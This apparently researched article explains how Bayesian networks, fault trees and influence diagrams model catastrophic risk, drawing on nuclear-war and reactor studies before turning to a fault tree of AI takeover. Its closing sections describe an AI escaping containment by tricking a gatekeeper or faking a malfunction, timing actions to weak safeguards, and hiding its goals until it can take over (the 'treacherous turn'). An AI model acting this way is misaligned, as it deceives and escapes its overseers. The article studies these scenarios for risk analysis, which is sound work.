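# Bayesian Network and Influence Diagram Models of Existential Risk from AI

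## Bayesian networks, fault trees and influence diagrams explained

Bayesian networks, fault trees and influence diagrams are graphs for reasoning about uncertain events. Safety engineers use fault trees to estimate how likely a reactor or a missile system is to fail, and decision analysts use influence diagrams to compare policies. Since about 2016, researchers and forecasters have applied all three to the question of how likely advanced artificial intelligence is to cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. They can't estimate this probability by counting past cases because there are none.

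Barrett and Baum (2016) did not use that definition in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, which maps the ways an AI far more intelligent than people might seize control from humanity. They deliberately left "major global catastrophe" undefined, because its meaning depends on moral questions such as the value of distant future generations. For the sake of the analysis, they assumed that humanity's loss of control over its own destiny does not by itself count. Someone who thinks that such a loss would destroy most of humanity's potential would count it, and would arrive at a higher probability.

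The probabilities in these models are mostly judgements. Heckerman (1996), in *A Tutorial on Learning With Bayesian Networks*, defines a Bayesian probability as a person's degree of belief in an event, which requires no repeated trials. One way to measure it uses a wheel of fortune with part of its face shaded. The person says whether the event or the wheel stopping in the shaded part is more likely, then adjusts the shaded part until the two seem equally likely. The shaded share of the wheel is the probability. Heckerman acknowledges that hardly anyone could tell 0.601 from 0.599 this way, though few decisions depend on so small a difference. A worse problem is that "will AI cause a catastrophe?" combines many smaller questions, and a person who answers it directly cannot see which of them affects the answer most. A graph separates these smaller questions.

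### Nodes, parents and tables

A Bayesian network has a *node* for each uncertain variable, such as whether anyone builds a certain kind of AI by 2070. An arrow from node A to node B means that the probability of B depends directly on the value of A, and A is called a *parent* of B. The arrows can't form a loop, so the network can't represent feedback, such as attackers and defenders who keep adapting to each other. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) lists this among the method's limits.

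Each node also has a *conditional probability table*, which lists the node's probabilities for every combination of its parents' values. A node without parents needs only a single prior probability.

A modeller who leaves out an arrow is also making a claim. *Evaluating influence diagrams with decision circuits* (Bhattacharjya and Shachter, 2012) gives the example of a network with two nodes, the weather and whether a friend brings an umbrella. A modeller who omits the arrow between them asserts that seeing the weather would not change one's belief about the umbrella.

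The graph and the tables together fix the *joint probability*, which is the probability that all the variables take one particular combination of values. The rule is to multiply the probabilities of the nodes, each given the values of its parents:

P(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = P(x₁ | parents of x₁) × P(x₂ | parents of x₂) × … × P(xₙ | parents of xₙ)

Heckerman derives this from the chain rule of probability, which holds for any events. With the variables in any order, their joint probability is the probability of the first, times that of the second given the first, times that of the third given the first two, and so on. The network leaves out conditions that make no difference. In Heckerman's example, a modeller wants to detect credit-card fraud from the cardholder's age and sex and from recent purchases of petrol and jewellery. Once we know whether the purchase is fraudulent, age and sex make no difference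 to the probability of a petrol purchase, so "given fraud, age and sex" shrinks to "given fraud". The probability of a jewellery purchase still depends on all three. A careless choice of order can leave every node joined to every other, so Heckerman advises drawing arrows from causes to their immediate effects, which almost always produces a valid network.

An arrow in a *causal model* means that one event helps cause another, so the model can be used to predict what an intervention would change. In an *argument network*, an arrow means that one claim affects the credibility of another, and the link need not be causal.

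### A worked example

*Uncertainty, Structure, and Optimal Integration*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum by a specialist in modelling inference problems, introduces the method with a toy case. It concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI with human-level abilities across most kinds of intellectual work, and the numbers are purely illustrative. Suppose that building an AGI is feasible by some date with probability 30%, and that if it is feasible, someone builds it with probability 80%. If it is not feasible, nobody can. Then:

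P(built) = 0.30 × 0.80 + 0.70 × 0 = 0.24

The 80% applies only if an AGI is feasible. Treating it as the overall probability is a mistake that psychologists call base-rate neglect.

Now we add a second parent, whether people have an incentive to build an AGI. We assume an incentive is 60% likely and independent of feasibility. The table for "built" then has four rows.

| Feasible? | Incentive? | Probability that someone builds it |
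|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 90% |
| Yes | No | 5% |
| No | Yes | 0% |
| No | No | 0% |

Only the first two rows contribute:

P(built) = 0.30 × 0.60 × 0.90 + 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.05 = 0.162 + 0.006 = 0.168, or about 17%

Adding a parent does not by itself change the result, so the essay isn't quite right to treat the fall from 24% to 17% as correcting the error of leaving incentive out. The fall comes entirely from a change in the probability that someone builds a feasible AGI, which was 80% in the first calculation and is 0.60 × 0.90 + 0.40 × 0.05 = 56% under the new table. A person who accepted the 90% and the 5% but wanted to keep the 80% would have to think an incentive about 88% likely instead of 60%. The extra parent therefore reveals an inconsistency between the estimates, and the person still has to decide which one to give up.

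With yes-or-no variables, each extra parent doubles the number of rows in the table, so two parents need 4 rows, five need 32 and ten would need 1,024. Each row needs a probability, such as how likely the event is if A and B hold but C and D do not, and nobody has ever thought about many of these combinations. Logic alone determines some rows, as with the two zeros above.

Even so, a sparse network needs far fewer probabilities than a table covering every combination of values. For twenty yes-or-no variables, the table has more than a million entries, while a network in which no node has more than two parents needs at most 80 probabilities. The network needs fewer because it leaves out arrows, and each missing arrow represents an assumption of independence that may be false.

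### Chains, common causes and common effects

In a *chain*, one node leads to a second and the second to a third, as feasibility leads to building and building to deployment. If developers who have an AGI deploy it with probability 90%, the simple version of the example gives a probability of 0.30 × 0.80 × 0.90, or about 22%, that people build and deploy an AGI. Once we know that the AGI exists, how feasible it looked beforehand does not change the probability of deployment.

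A *common effect* is a node with two or more parents, such as "built" in the table above. Its parents, feasibility and incentive, start out independent but become dependent once the effect is known. Suppose the date passes and nobody has built an AGI. The probability that it was feasible drops from 30% to about 16%. Learning that the incentive existed lowers the probability further, to about 4%, because a lack of incentive can no longer explain why nobody built one. Learning instead that the incentive was missing raises it from 16% to about 29%.

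A *common cause* is a parent with several children, and this is where simple multiplication goes wrong. The essay suggests that incentive may affect deployment as well as building. To put invented numbers on that, suppose developers deploy an existing AGI with probability 90% if there is an incentive and 10% if there is not. Averaged over the 60% chance of an incentive, that comes to 58%. It is tempting to multiply 58% by the 16.8% for building and report 9.7%. The correct calculation keeps the two cases apart:

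P(built and deployed) = 0.30 × (0.60 × 0.90 × 0.90 + 0.40 × 0.05 × 0.10) = 0.146

The shortcut gives a result that is a third too low. On these numbers, an incentive is present in 96% of the cases in which someone builds an AGI, and deployment is likely when there is an incentive. The probability of deployment *given that the AGI exists* is therefore 87%, and 16.8% × 87% gives the correct 14.6%. Multiplying works when each probability is conditional on the earlier steps, but multiplying unconditional probabilities is safe only when the events are independent. If a shared parent makes one event more likely and the other less likely, the simple product is too high.

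Pieces of evidence can also share a parent. The essay quotes a story about Abraham Lincoln, who refused to treat a second report of some news as confirmation until he knew it wasn't the same story arriving through another channel. Averaging two experts' opinions raises the same problem when both opinions rest on the same book.

Tracking all this by hand soon becomes impractical. Jackson and colleagues point out that a model with five inputs has ten pairs that might be correlated, and a model with ten inputs has forty-five. They report that most current models of AI risk assume the inputs are independent, an assumption they consider rarely justified.

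### Fault trees

A fault tree starts from an unwanted outcome, the *top event*, and works down to the basic events that could combine to produce it. Engineers introduced the method in 1961 to study a missile launch control system, according to Jahanian (2025), in *Basic Computations in Fault Tree Analysis*. Its first large-scale use was the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, which estimated the probability of catastrophic accidents at nuclear plants. (Event trees, a related tool, run in the opposite direction: they start from a single initiating event and branch forward through the successes and failures that might follow.)

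Logic gates join the levels of the tree. The output of an AND gate occurs only if all its inputs occur. An OR gate needs at least one of them, and a NOT gate turns an event into its absence. For two independent events A and B, the arithmetic is:

- AND: P(A) × P(B)
- OR: P(A) + P(B) − P(A) × P(B)
- NOT: 1 − P(A)

The OR formula subtracts the product so that the case where both events happen is not counted twice. If A and B are not independent, the product in both the AND and OR formulas must use P(B | A), the probability of B given A, instead of P(B).

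A fault tree gate is equivalent to a Bayesian network node whose table contains only zeros and ones. If AGI arrived if and only if it was feasible and people had an incentive, the example would be an AND gate and the answer would be 0.30 × 0.60 = 18%. The table above gives 16.8% because it uses 90% instead of certainty and 5% instead of impossibility. The main advantage of a network over a fault tree is that it allows these intermediate probabilities, but someone has to supply them.

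Jahanian analyzes a small industrial case, a safety system with two paths for detecting a hazard and two valves for containing it. The system fails if both detection paths fail or if both valves fail. Jahanian reduces the fault tree to seven *minimal cut sets*, the smallest combinations of basic events that are enough to cause the top event. The probability that the system is out of action at a given moment is about 4.5 in 100,000. The failure of both valves accounts for about 4.3 of that 4.5, so an engineer who wanted a safer system would start with the valves.

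The calculation treats the basic events as independent, which is standard for fault trees. Where engineers know that one cause could disable several components at once, they add it as a separate event. *Average probability of a dangerous failure on demand* (2015), a comparison of methods for safety systems, describes trees with one basic event for the independent failures of each channel and another for failures common to all channels. Each sensor in Jahanian's example has about a 9 in 10,000 probability of being out of action, so the probability that two independent sensors are both out is less than one in a million. If whatever disabled one sensor always disabled the other, the joint probability would be about 9 in 10,000, more than a thousand times higher. Two safeguards on an AI system would likewise fail together if both relied on the same mistaken theory.

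### Influence diagrams and the value of information

The models described so far do not represent choices. Ronald Howard and James Matheson introduced influence diagrams in 1981 for decisions under uncertainty. *Myopic Value of Information in Influence Diagrams* (Jensen, 2013) describes an influence diagram as a Bayesian network with decision variables and a utility function added. Ovals usually stand for uncertain variables, rectangles for decisions and diamonds for values. A *decision node*, such as whether to fund a research programme, has no probability table because someone chooses its value. A *value node* assigns each outcome a utility, which is a number for how good or bad it is. Solving the diagram means finding the choice with the highest expected utility, which is the average of the utilities weighted by their probabilities.

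Arrows into a decision node, unlike other arrows, show what the decision-maker will know when choosing. Nobody can observe the consequences of a decision before making it, so these arrows cannot start from a node that the decision affects.

Barrett and Baum use the term "influence diagram" more loosely, for networks with decision nodes and no value node. Such a diagram can show that an intervention would make a catastrophe less likely, but not whether the reduction is worth the cost.

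A diagram with a value node can be used to calculate the *value of information*, which is how much learning the answer to a question would, on average, improve a decision or a forecast. For a decision, *Efficient Value of Information Computation* (Shachter, 2013) calculates it by solving the same diagram twice, once with the uncertain variable hidden from the decision-maker and once with it visible before the choice. The probabilities and utilities are the same both times.

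This version of Bhattacharjya and Shachter's umbrella example uses numbers added here for illustration. The chance of rain is 30%. Staying dry without carrying an umbrella has a utility of 1, carrying one has a utility of 0.8 in any weather, and getting soaked has a utility of 0. Without a forecast, leaving the umbrella at home has an expected utility of 0.7, so the friend should carry it for a utility of 0.8. With a perfect forecast, she carries it only on wet days, and her expected utility rises to 0.30 × 0.8 + 0.70 × 1 = 0.94. The forecast is therefore worth 0.14, and she should not give up more utility than that to get it.

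Information of this kind can never have negative value, because the decision-maker can ignore it, but it can easily be worth nothing. If the umbrella were no trouble to carry, she would take it every day, and even a perfectly accurate forecast would not change what she did. So a question can be deeply uncertain and fascinating, yet not worth the effort of answering before a given decision.

### Uncertainty about the model itself

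A *point estimate* is a single probability without a range, and it can hide several kinds of doubt. *Parameter uncertainty* is doubt about the numbers in a model whose structure one accepts, such as whether the chance of an incentive is 60% or 40%. *Structural uncertainty* is doubt about which nodes and links the model should contain.

Barrett and Baum faced structural uncertainty when they diagrammed how human efforts to give an AI safe goals might fail. They could not tell whether the failure of one safety measure would be enough or whether all of them would have to fail. So they labelled the gates "AND/OR?" and proposed running the model both ways, perhaps assigning each a probability. The choice of gate can affect the result more than disagreements about the inputs. Two independent events with probabilities of 30% and 60% give 18% through an AND gate and 72% through an OR gate. Both inputs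 would have to rise to about 85% for the AND gate to give 72%.

*Second-order uncertainty* is a spread of possible values for a probability, often used to represent disagreement among experts. The Effective Altruism Forum essay describes two hypothetical groups of 100 experts who estimate the chance of AGI by 2070. The estimates range from 48% to 52% in one group and from 20% to 80% in the other, but both groups average 50%. The spread makes no difference to a single bet on whether AGI arrives by 2070, because the fair odds depend only on the average.

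Disagreement among experts matters when the event is one step among several. Suppose half of a panel gives 20% to each of two successive steps, and the other half gives 80% to each. Both steps average 50%, and multiplying the averages gives 25%. But the first half of the panel gives both steps happening a 4% chance, and the second half gives it 64%, which averages 34%. A modeller who draws the two inputs independently will get 25%. To get 34%, the modeller has to draw both numbers from the same expert each time.

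## Models of nuclear war and pandemics as templates

Models of nuclear accidents and nuclear war have an advantage over models of AI catastrophe because some of their inputs come from records of real events. Reactor pump failures and false alarms from early-warning systems are common enough to count. Estimating how likely these small failures are to lead to a disaster is harder, because such disasters have happened rarely or never.

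### The Reactor Safety Study

By 1975, American commercial reactors of the main types had run for about 200 reactor-years without melting their fuel, so nobody could estimate the risk of a meltdown by counting meltdowns. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) built its estimate from the chances of smaller failures. Analysts used event trees to trace what could follow a fault such as a burst cooling pipe. They then used fault trees to calculate how likely each safety system was to fail, from data on pumps, pipes and valves and on mistakes by operators and maintenance crews. Adding up the paths to a meltdown gave a chance of about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year, or 1 in 200 per year for the hundred reactors expected by about 1980.

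The analysts conceded they could not prove they had considered every accident sequence, but thought it unlikely they had missed one that would change the total much. An outside review led by the physicist Harold Lewis praised the method but called some calculations "indefensible", according to the NRC's history, *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011). The reviewers also objected that the executive summary ignored the uncertainty in the probabilities. The NRC withdrew its endorsement of the summary and accepted the reviewers' warning about the study's absolute risk values.

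Two months later, in 1979, an accident destroyed a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The study had found that small losses of coolant and operator error added significantly to the risk of a meltdown, and both contributed to the accident. Regulators returned to the method for several purposes, including setting priorities for research and inspections.

The 1975 study's list of causes has held up better than its estimate of the total core-melt rate. Rose and Sweeting (2016) counted past core-melt accidents and found one per 3,704 reactor-years, more than five times the rate the study estimated. The comparison is rough, since the 1975 study covered only the American water-cooled designs of its day. But Raju (2014), in *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents*, tested the industry's predicted accident rates against the record and concluded that the record rules them out at a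 very high confidence level.

Meltdowns are so rare that near misses are valuable data. Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues (2018), in *Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power*, estimate the frequency of core damage from precursors, events that went part of the way towards it. They recommend using these statistics to complement fault-tree and event-tree analysis, whose defects they find most noticeable when it is used to estimate the absolute level of overall risk.

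### False alarms and inadvertent nuclear war

A nuclear war is *inadvertent* if one country mistakes a false alarm for an attack and launches what its leaders believe is a counterattack. Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, estimated how often the United States or Russia would do this. Baum, de Neufville and Barrett (2018), in *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War*, reduce the core of that model to one line:

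annual rate of inadvertent war = annual rate of false alarms × P₁ × P₂ × P₃

P₁ and P₂ are the probabilities that an alarm passes the first and second stages of review, and P₃ is the probability that leaders then launch. Each is conditional on the step before.

In the American system, a signal from either satellite or radar sensors prompts a Missile Display Conference, where operators investigate. If the other type of sensor corroborates the signal, they call a Threat Assessment Conference. If confidence is high, the alarm goes to a Missile Attack Conference, where the president and the secretary of defense must decide whether to launch before the apparent attack could prevent a coordinated response. Barrett and colleagues assume the Russian procedure is equivalent.

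An OR gate at the top of the full fault tree combines launches during calm periods with launches during a crisis between the two countries. Barrett and colleagues assume that officials need less evidence in a crisis, so a signal from one type of sensor can reach the leaders if nobody has explained it before the time for a decision runs out. The tree also separates ordinary false alarms, whose past causes include weather, wild animals and a faulty computer chip, from a nuclear terrorist attack that one country blames on the other.

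The main inputs come from the article and from Barrett, Baum and Hostetler's *Appendix and Supplement* (2013):

| Input | Values | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| First-level alarms per year | 43 to 255 | US records, 1977–1983 |
| Second-level alarms per year | None (probability 4/7) or two (3/7) | US records, 1977–1983 |
| Probability of a crisis in a year | 0 to 6%, most likely 2% | One to three events in 50 years |
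| Length of a crisis | 13 to 30 days | Cuban missile crisis |
| Average time to explain a first-level alarm | 1 to 6 minutes, most likely 3.5 | Earlier analyses |
| Russian decision time in a crisis, land-based missiles | 9 to 23 minutes, most likely 16 | Earlier analyses |
| Russian decision time in a crisis, submarine missiles | 0 to 1 minute, most likely about 0 | Earlier analyses |
| Probability of launch in calm periods | 0 to 1, average 1/3 | One incident, in 1995 |
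| Probability of launch in a crisis | 0 to 1, average 1/2 | No incidents |

Decision time matters because most alarms have an innocent explanation that operators will find if they have a few minutes. If the time needed to find it follows an exponential distribution with mean y, the probability that an alarm is still unexplained after w minutes is e^(−w/y). If y is 3.5 minutes and operators have 16 minutes to decide, this probability is about 1%. It rises to 100% if they have no time to decide, as when missiles seem to come from a submarine just offshore.

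The launch probabilities rest on much less evidence. Where an event has never happened in n opportunities, Barrett and colleagues start by treating every probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely, then update on the n cases. The resulting distribution is f(p) = (n + 1)(1 − p)ⁿ, with a mean of 1/(n + 2). They found one relevant case for calm periods, in 1995, when Russian leaders considered a response to what turned out to be a Norwegian scientific rocket but did not launch. With n = 1, the mean probability of a launch is one third. That figure comes mostly from the starting assumption, since one case can't shift it far. A modeller who initially thought presidents less likely to launch would get a much lower figure.

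When the same formula is applied to the step before, lower alarm rates reduce the estimated risk less than proportionally. Suppose for illustration that one country has had two second-level alarms a year for 37 years and that none reached its leaders. After 74 such alarms, the formula gives the next one an average probability of 1/76 of reaching them. Alarms would then reach the leaders at a rate of 2/76, or about 2.6% a year, and multiplying by one third gives a launch rate of about 0.9% a year. If alarms were half as common, only 37 would have occurred, the probability would rise to 1/39, and alarms would still reach the leaders at about 2.6% a year. Barrett and colleagues report this effect in their own results. Their use of the formula at this step is also hard to reconcile with the Norwegian rocket, which they count as an alarm that did reach the leaders. In the illustration, including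 it would double the estimate.

They drew 10,000 sets of inputs from these distributions. The annual probability of inadvertent war averaged about 2%, with a median of 0.9% and a 90% interval from 0.02% to 7%. If leaders never believe warnings in calm periods, the average falls to 1% and the interval is 0.001% to 5%. Crises therefore account for about half of the risk, although the model's most likely inputs imply that the two countries spend an average of ten hours a year in crisis.

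At a constant annual rate λ, the probability of at least one war in t years is 1 − e^(−λt). Over fifty years, the two ends of the interval correspond to probabilities of about 1% and 97%.

Four inputs most affected the spread: the time leaders have to decide, the number of second-level alarms, the chance that an apparent attack comes from land rather than from a submarine, and the probability of a launch. The probability of nuclear terrorism was also very uncertain, but it hardly affected the result because ordinary false alarms are much more common.

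The model is more useful for comparing policies. If one country credibly kept its missile submarines far from the other's coast, the median annual probability would fall from 0.9% to 0.5%, or to 0.3% if both did. If both countries secretly took their forces off alert half of the time, the risk would roughly halve. An error in the launch probability would change the figures with and without each policy by the same proportion, so these comparisons would mostly hold.

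Barrett and colleagues ran two undemanding checks on the total. First, there had been no such war in the 37 years from 1975 to 2012, which rules out a constant annual probability above 8% with 95% confidence. Their average of 2% is below that limit, but so is an estimate a thousand times lower. They acknowledge that many readers will find 8% too high to be much of a test. They also compared their result with the engineer Martin Hellman's estimate of about 1% a year for the risk of nuclear war between the two countries. That is close to their median of 0.9%, but Hellman's figure covers wars from all causes. The two estimates are also not fully independent, because Barrett and colleagues took their probability of a crisis from Hellman's work.

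### Fourteen scenarios and sixty incidents

Barrett and colleagues left out wars that a country starts on purpose. Baum and colleagues tried to include every route to nuclear war between any nuclear-armed states, and listed fourteen scenarios in two branches. In one branch, a state that knows it is not under nuclear attack strikes first. This branch has six scenarios, because a direct conventional war, a proxy war or a crisis can each escalate intentionally or inadvertently.

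In the other branch, a state wrongly believes that a nuclear attack has begun. Four of the scenarios start with a real explosion that is not an act of war:

- someone detonates a state's weapon without authority
- a group such as a terrorist organization detonates a weapon it built itself
- a state's weapon goes off by accident on its own soil
- a state's weapon goes off by accident on foreign soil

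The other four start with a false alarm, which can come from a military exercise, a civilian event such as a rocket launch, human error or faulty equipment.

The total rate is the rate of threats times the probability that one provokes a first strike, plus the rate of false beliefs times the probability that one provokes a "retaliation". Baum and colleagues point out that all four numbers rise when international tension is high. Because tension is a common cause of all four, multiplying their long-run averages would give too low a total.

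Baum and colleagues do not put numbers in their model, and an earlier model by Hellman, from 2008, helps to show why. It covers only wars that grow out of a confrontation like the Cuban missile crisis. Hellman estimated from history that events capable of starting such a crisis occur at a rate of 0.06 a year and that a third of them lead to one. There are no historical data on how often a crisis leads to the use of a nuclear weapon, or how often the first use leads to full-scale war, so he gave each step a range of 10% to 50%. Multiplying the four numbers gives an annual probability of full-scale war between 0.02% and 0.5%, a 25-fold range that comes entirely from the two steps without data. Baum and colleagues add that the first two numbers should arguably have had ranges as well, since the 0.06 is based on only three events. In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, Hellman argues that the method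 is promising for nuclear deterrence but that carrying it over from engineering is a significant challenge.

Counting nuclear wars directly is no more reliable. One nuclear war in 72 years suggests a rate of 1 in 72 per year, but that war, the Second World War, began before nuclear weapons existed and ended when only one country had them. The absence of a large nuclear war is also weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because few people might be left to study the record if one had happened (a selection effect).

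As a first step towards better numbers, Baum and colleagues compiled sixty historical incidents and matched them to the scenarios. Turning these into probabilities requires judging how close each came to war, and historians disagree. During the Cuban missile crisis, American forces dropped depth charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface, unaware that it carried a nuclear torpedo. By some accounts, the commander ordered the torpedo readied and a fellow officer, Vasili Arkhipov, refused to allow the launch. By others, the crew never came close to firing it. The counts also depend on who keeps records, and Baum and colleagues expect that they found a larger share of the incidents involving the United States, which is comparatively open, than of those involving other countries.

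### A pandemic from a laboratory

Barrett and colleagues expressed their result as an annual probability partly so that people could compare it with other catastrophic risks, including pandemics. A pandemic that starts with a laboratory accident can take the form of a chain like Hellman's:

annual rate of pandemics = annual rate of infections among laboratory staff × P(an infected worker starts an outbreak) × P(the outbreak escapes control)

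Laboratories can count infections among their staff, although they may not report them all. For a pathogen that has never circulated among people, the probability that an outbreak escapes control has to come from judgement or from analogy with other diseases. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the laboratories concerned have one infection every ten years between them and that one in ten infections starts an outbreak. If the chance that an outbreak escapes control is 1%, the annual rate of uncontrolled outbreaks is 1 in 10,000. If the chance is 50%, the rate is 1 in 200, so two people who accept the same accident records could still reach estimates that differ by a factor of fifty.

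### Advice to governments

In 2016, the research organization RAND published simple fault trees of three pathways to inadvertent war and noted that the United States did not appear to have a consistently used method for assessing the risk. Congress later asked the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine to examine the subject. Their report, *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023), concluded that direct evidence is fundamentally lacking and that expert judgement is often all analysts have. The committee thought that comparing how options change the risk may be more useful to decision-makers than estimating the absolute risk. The submarine example and the history of the Reactor Safety Study support this view.

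A second volume, the National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2024), reported that US agencies often analyze narrow questions about nuclear risk but seldom the overall risk. Officials commonly relied on leaders' judgement, informed by intelligence, or planned for the worst or the most likely case. Officials who consider only one or two scenarios can miss rare routes to disaster. Intelligence agencies study what adversaries might do, but not how American plans would interact with those actions. The National Academies also held that a reliable analysis must, in principle, describe every path from the present to the outcome.

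More recent work focuses on forecasting specific events. The Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) argues that estimating the probability of such events can help governments manage escalation in a conflict between nuclear-armed states.

### What carries over to AI

Barrett and Baum cited the nuclear-war model as a precedent for their fault tree of AI catastrophe. The easiest part of the method to apply to AI is breaking the outcome into steps. The Reactor Safety Study was useful for showing how a meltdown might start, even though its estimate of the overall probability was probably too low. A model of AI risk could likewise identify a weak safeguard without giving a credible overall probability.

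Near misses can help too, if a model specifies the steps they inform. The Norwegian rocket counts as evidence about launch decisions because the fault tree includes a step at which leaders decide whether to launch. An AI system's escape from a restriction would provide some evidence about containment, but little about whether the system could defeat a human response. Experts could also disagree about how close the escape came to causing harm, as they do about the Soviet submarine. Unlike historians of nuclear war, AI researchers can test systems deliberately, and some later models of cyberattacks use test results as inputs.

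An upper bound from years without a catastrophe is much weaker for AI. The calculation that gives 8% after 37 years gives 63% after three, and it counts only years in which systems capable of causing the catastrophe existed, so there are no trials until such systems exist.

The nuclear models also depend on a fairly stable technology. Barrett and colleagues had to assume that false-alarm rates from 1977 to 1983 still held three decades later. They could defend this partly because both countries still relied on satellites and radar to check each other. Evidence about one generation of AI systems may not apply to the next, even a year or two later. Reactor engineers can list in advance most of the ways a plant might fail, but as Jackson and colleagues point out, general-purpose AI systems work in open-ended settings and can fail in ways that hide their errors.

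The most serious difference is that a capable AI might adapt to its safeguards. Pumps and radars can't time their failures, so multiplying their failure rates makes sense if they share no common cause. Barrett and colleagues treated terrorists the same way, as if they attacked on random dates. When the model assumes that leaders believe warnings only during a crisis, an attack has to coincide with a crisis to matter. This assumption cuts the rate of top-level false alarms caused by terrorism from 6 in 10,000 a year to less than 1 in a million. Terrorists who waited for a crisis, or provoked one, would remove much of that protection, and Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that they may have underestimated the risk for this reason. An AI that could tell when its safeguards were weakest would create the same problem, because each safeguard's average failure rate would no longer be the relevant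 one.

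## A fault tree of catastrophe from superintelligence

Barrett and Baum call their fault tree ASI-PATH (Artificial Superintelligence Pathways Model). They took its structure from published work, including the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). They left out probabilities because estimating them rigorously would have taken much more research.

The scenario begins when people build a *seed AI*, which can produce a more intelligent successor by improving its own software or hardware. In a process called *takeoff*, each generation improves on the last until at least one AI is superintelligent, meaning significantly more intelligent than people in all respects. It then gains a *decisive strategic advantage*, Bostrom's term for a lead big enough to allow complete world domination, and uses it in a way that causes a catastrophe. The AI could do this without having a goal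 of hurting anyone. Barrett and Baum cite the example of an AI whose only goal is to play chess well and which hoards the world's resources to play better.

### The six conditions

At the top of the tree, an AND gate joins two events: an AI gains a decisive advantage, and it acts unsafely. Each of these requires three conditions, so the scenario needs all six:

1. Superintelligence through takeoff is possible.
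2. People create a seed AI.
3. Containment fails, so the AI gains a decisive advantage.
4. Human attempts to make the AI's goals safe fail.
5. The AI does not make its own goals safe.
6. Nothing deters the AI from acting unsafely.

Experts dispute several of these conditions. Some doubt that people could ever build an AI with human-level intelligence, or that such an AI could improve itself into a superintelligence. Others suggest that any sufficiently intelligent mind would become cooperative, which would prevent the fifth condition from being met. On deterrence, Bostrom argues that an AI able to dominate the world would have nothing to fear from anyone.

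### Three branches in detail

Below "people create a seed AI", the tree splits into alternative routes, any of which is enough. One is *whole brain emulation*, a working digital copy of a human brain. It requires three steps, so it has an AND gate of its own: someone must scan a brain in enough detail, translate the scan into a digital representation, and run the simulation. Another route is an AI of new design, which could be:

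- an artificial general intelligence, perhaps emerging from a network of simpler AIs
- a specialist that is worse than people at most things but very good at programming and AI research
- a system based partly on the human brain
- some other design

The containment branch has two layers of protection. Limits on takeoff might stop the AI from becoming superintelligent, and other restrictions might contain it if it does. Takeoff can be *hard* (too fast for people to intervene) or *soft* (slow enough that they can). Either kind can come from more hardware, better hardware or better software. Containment of a superintelligence can fail because nobody tries it or because the AI escapes, for example by tricking a human gatekeeper or faking a malfunction so that someone switches the restrictions off.

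Barrett and Baum describe the gate between these two layers inconsistently. They write that containment fails if either layer fails, but then explain that the AI must both take off and escape. The second reading fits better because they define containment as anything that keeps an AI from gaining a decisive advantage, and either layer could do that alone.

The branch for human attempts to make goals safe covers two main approaches and a catch-all for others. Some researchers want a mathematical proof, before launch, that the AI's goals will stay safe as it improves itself. Others would train the AI with rewards and punishments during takeoff, which is possible only if takeoff is soft. Each of the three categories can fail in five ways: nobody tries it, the theory is wrong, the implementation has a bug, an adversary interferes, or something else happens. Each failure can occur before or during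 takeoff, which makes thirty basic events.

A second version of this branch lists safety measures instead, and it contains the "AND/OR?" gates. Developers might build four kinds of measure into the seed AI (safe goals, stable goals, openness to later training, and others) and take further measures during takeoff. One uncertain gate joins the four built-in measures, and another joins that group to the takeoff measures. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the four built-in measures, and the takeoff measures as a group, has an independent 50% chance of failing. If any one success is enough, the chance that goal safety fails is 3%. If every measure has to succeed, it is 97%. If there is one gate of each kind, it is 47% or 53%, depending on which is which. Barrett and Baum conclude that research into which combinations of measures are necessary would be valuable.

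### What the logic shows without numbers

Because AND gates join the six conditions, blocking any one of them prevents the scenario. The scenario also can't be more likely than its least likely condition. Someone who is 95% confident that people can contain a superintelligence must put the scenario's probability at 5% or less, whatever they think about the other five conditions.

But containment has to work every time. If ten projects each launched a seed AI with an independent 5% chance of catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 40%. A safe superintelligence that restrained the others would lower that chance, and Barrett and Baum count such enforcement as a form of containment.

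The six conditions can also share causes, as building and deploying an AGI did in the earlier example. Takeoff speed is one such cause, because a hard takeoff leaves no time to contain the AI or train it. Suppose hard and soft takeoffs are equally likely, and that containment and goal safety each fail 90% of the time in a hard takeoff and 30% of the time in a soft one. Each fails 60% of the time on average, and multiplying these averages, as if the failures were independent, gives a 36% chance that both fail. The correct probability is 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 45%. Deception is another shared cause, because an AI that convincingly fakes good goals gives its developers no reason to retrain or contain it.

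Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, imagine ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail at once is one in ten billion, but if the safeguards always fail together, it is 10%.

To see which case is closer to reality, Dung and Mai compared seven techniques for making AI safe against seven conditions that might defeat them. Three of the techniques are easy to add to current training methods: learning from human ratings, learning from another AI's ratings, and using a weaker supervisor to train a stronger model. They argue that five of the seven conditions threaten all three. These include a model that learns early in training to fake good behaviour, and tasks on which judging an answer is no easier than producing it. Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory, and it rests on argument instead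 of measured failure rates. Still, it gives a specific reason to doubt that multiplying the failure rates of these three techniques would give the correct probability that all three fail.

### Bostrom against Goertzel

Baum, Barrett and Yampolskiy (2017), in *Modeling and Interpreting Expert Disagreement About Artificial Superintelligence*, estimated probabilities for three of the six conditions, using a published disagreement between Bostrom and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel. They inferred the probabilities from each man's arguments, without asking either man for his own, and decided for themselves how much weight to give each position.

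Bostrom and Goertzel disagree about containment, specifically whether people would notice an AI's bad goals in time. Bostrom warns of a "treacherous turn", in which an AI realizes that people would reprogram it if they saw its real goals, so it behaves well until it is strong enough to take over. Goertzel thinks an AI would give itself away before it learned to lie that well, a scenario Baum and colleagues named the "sordid stumble".

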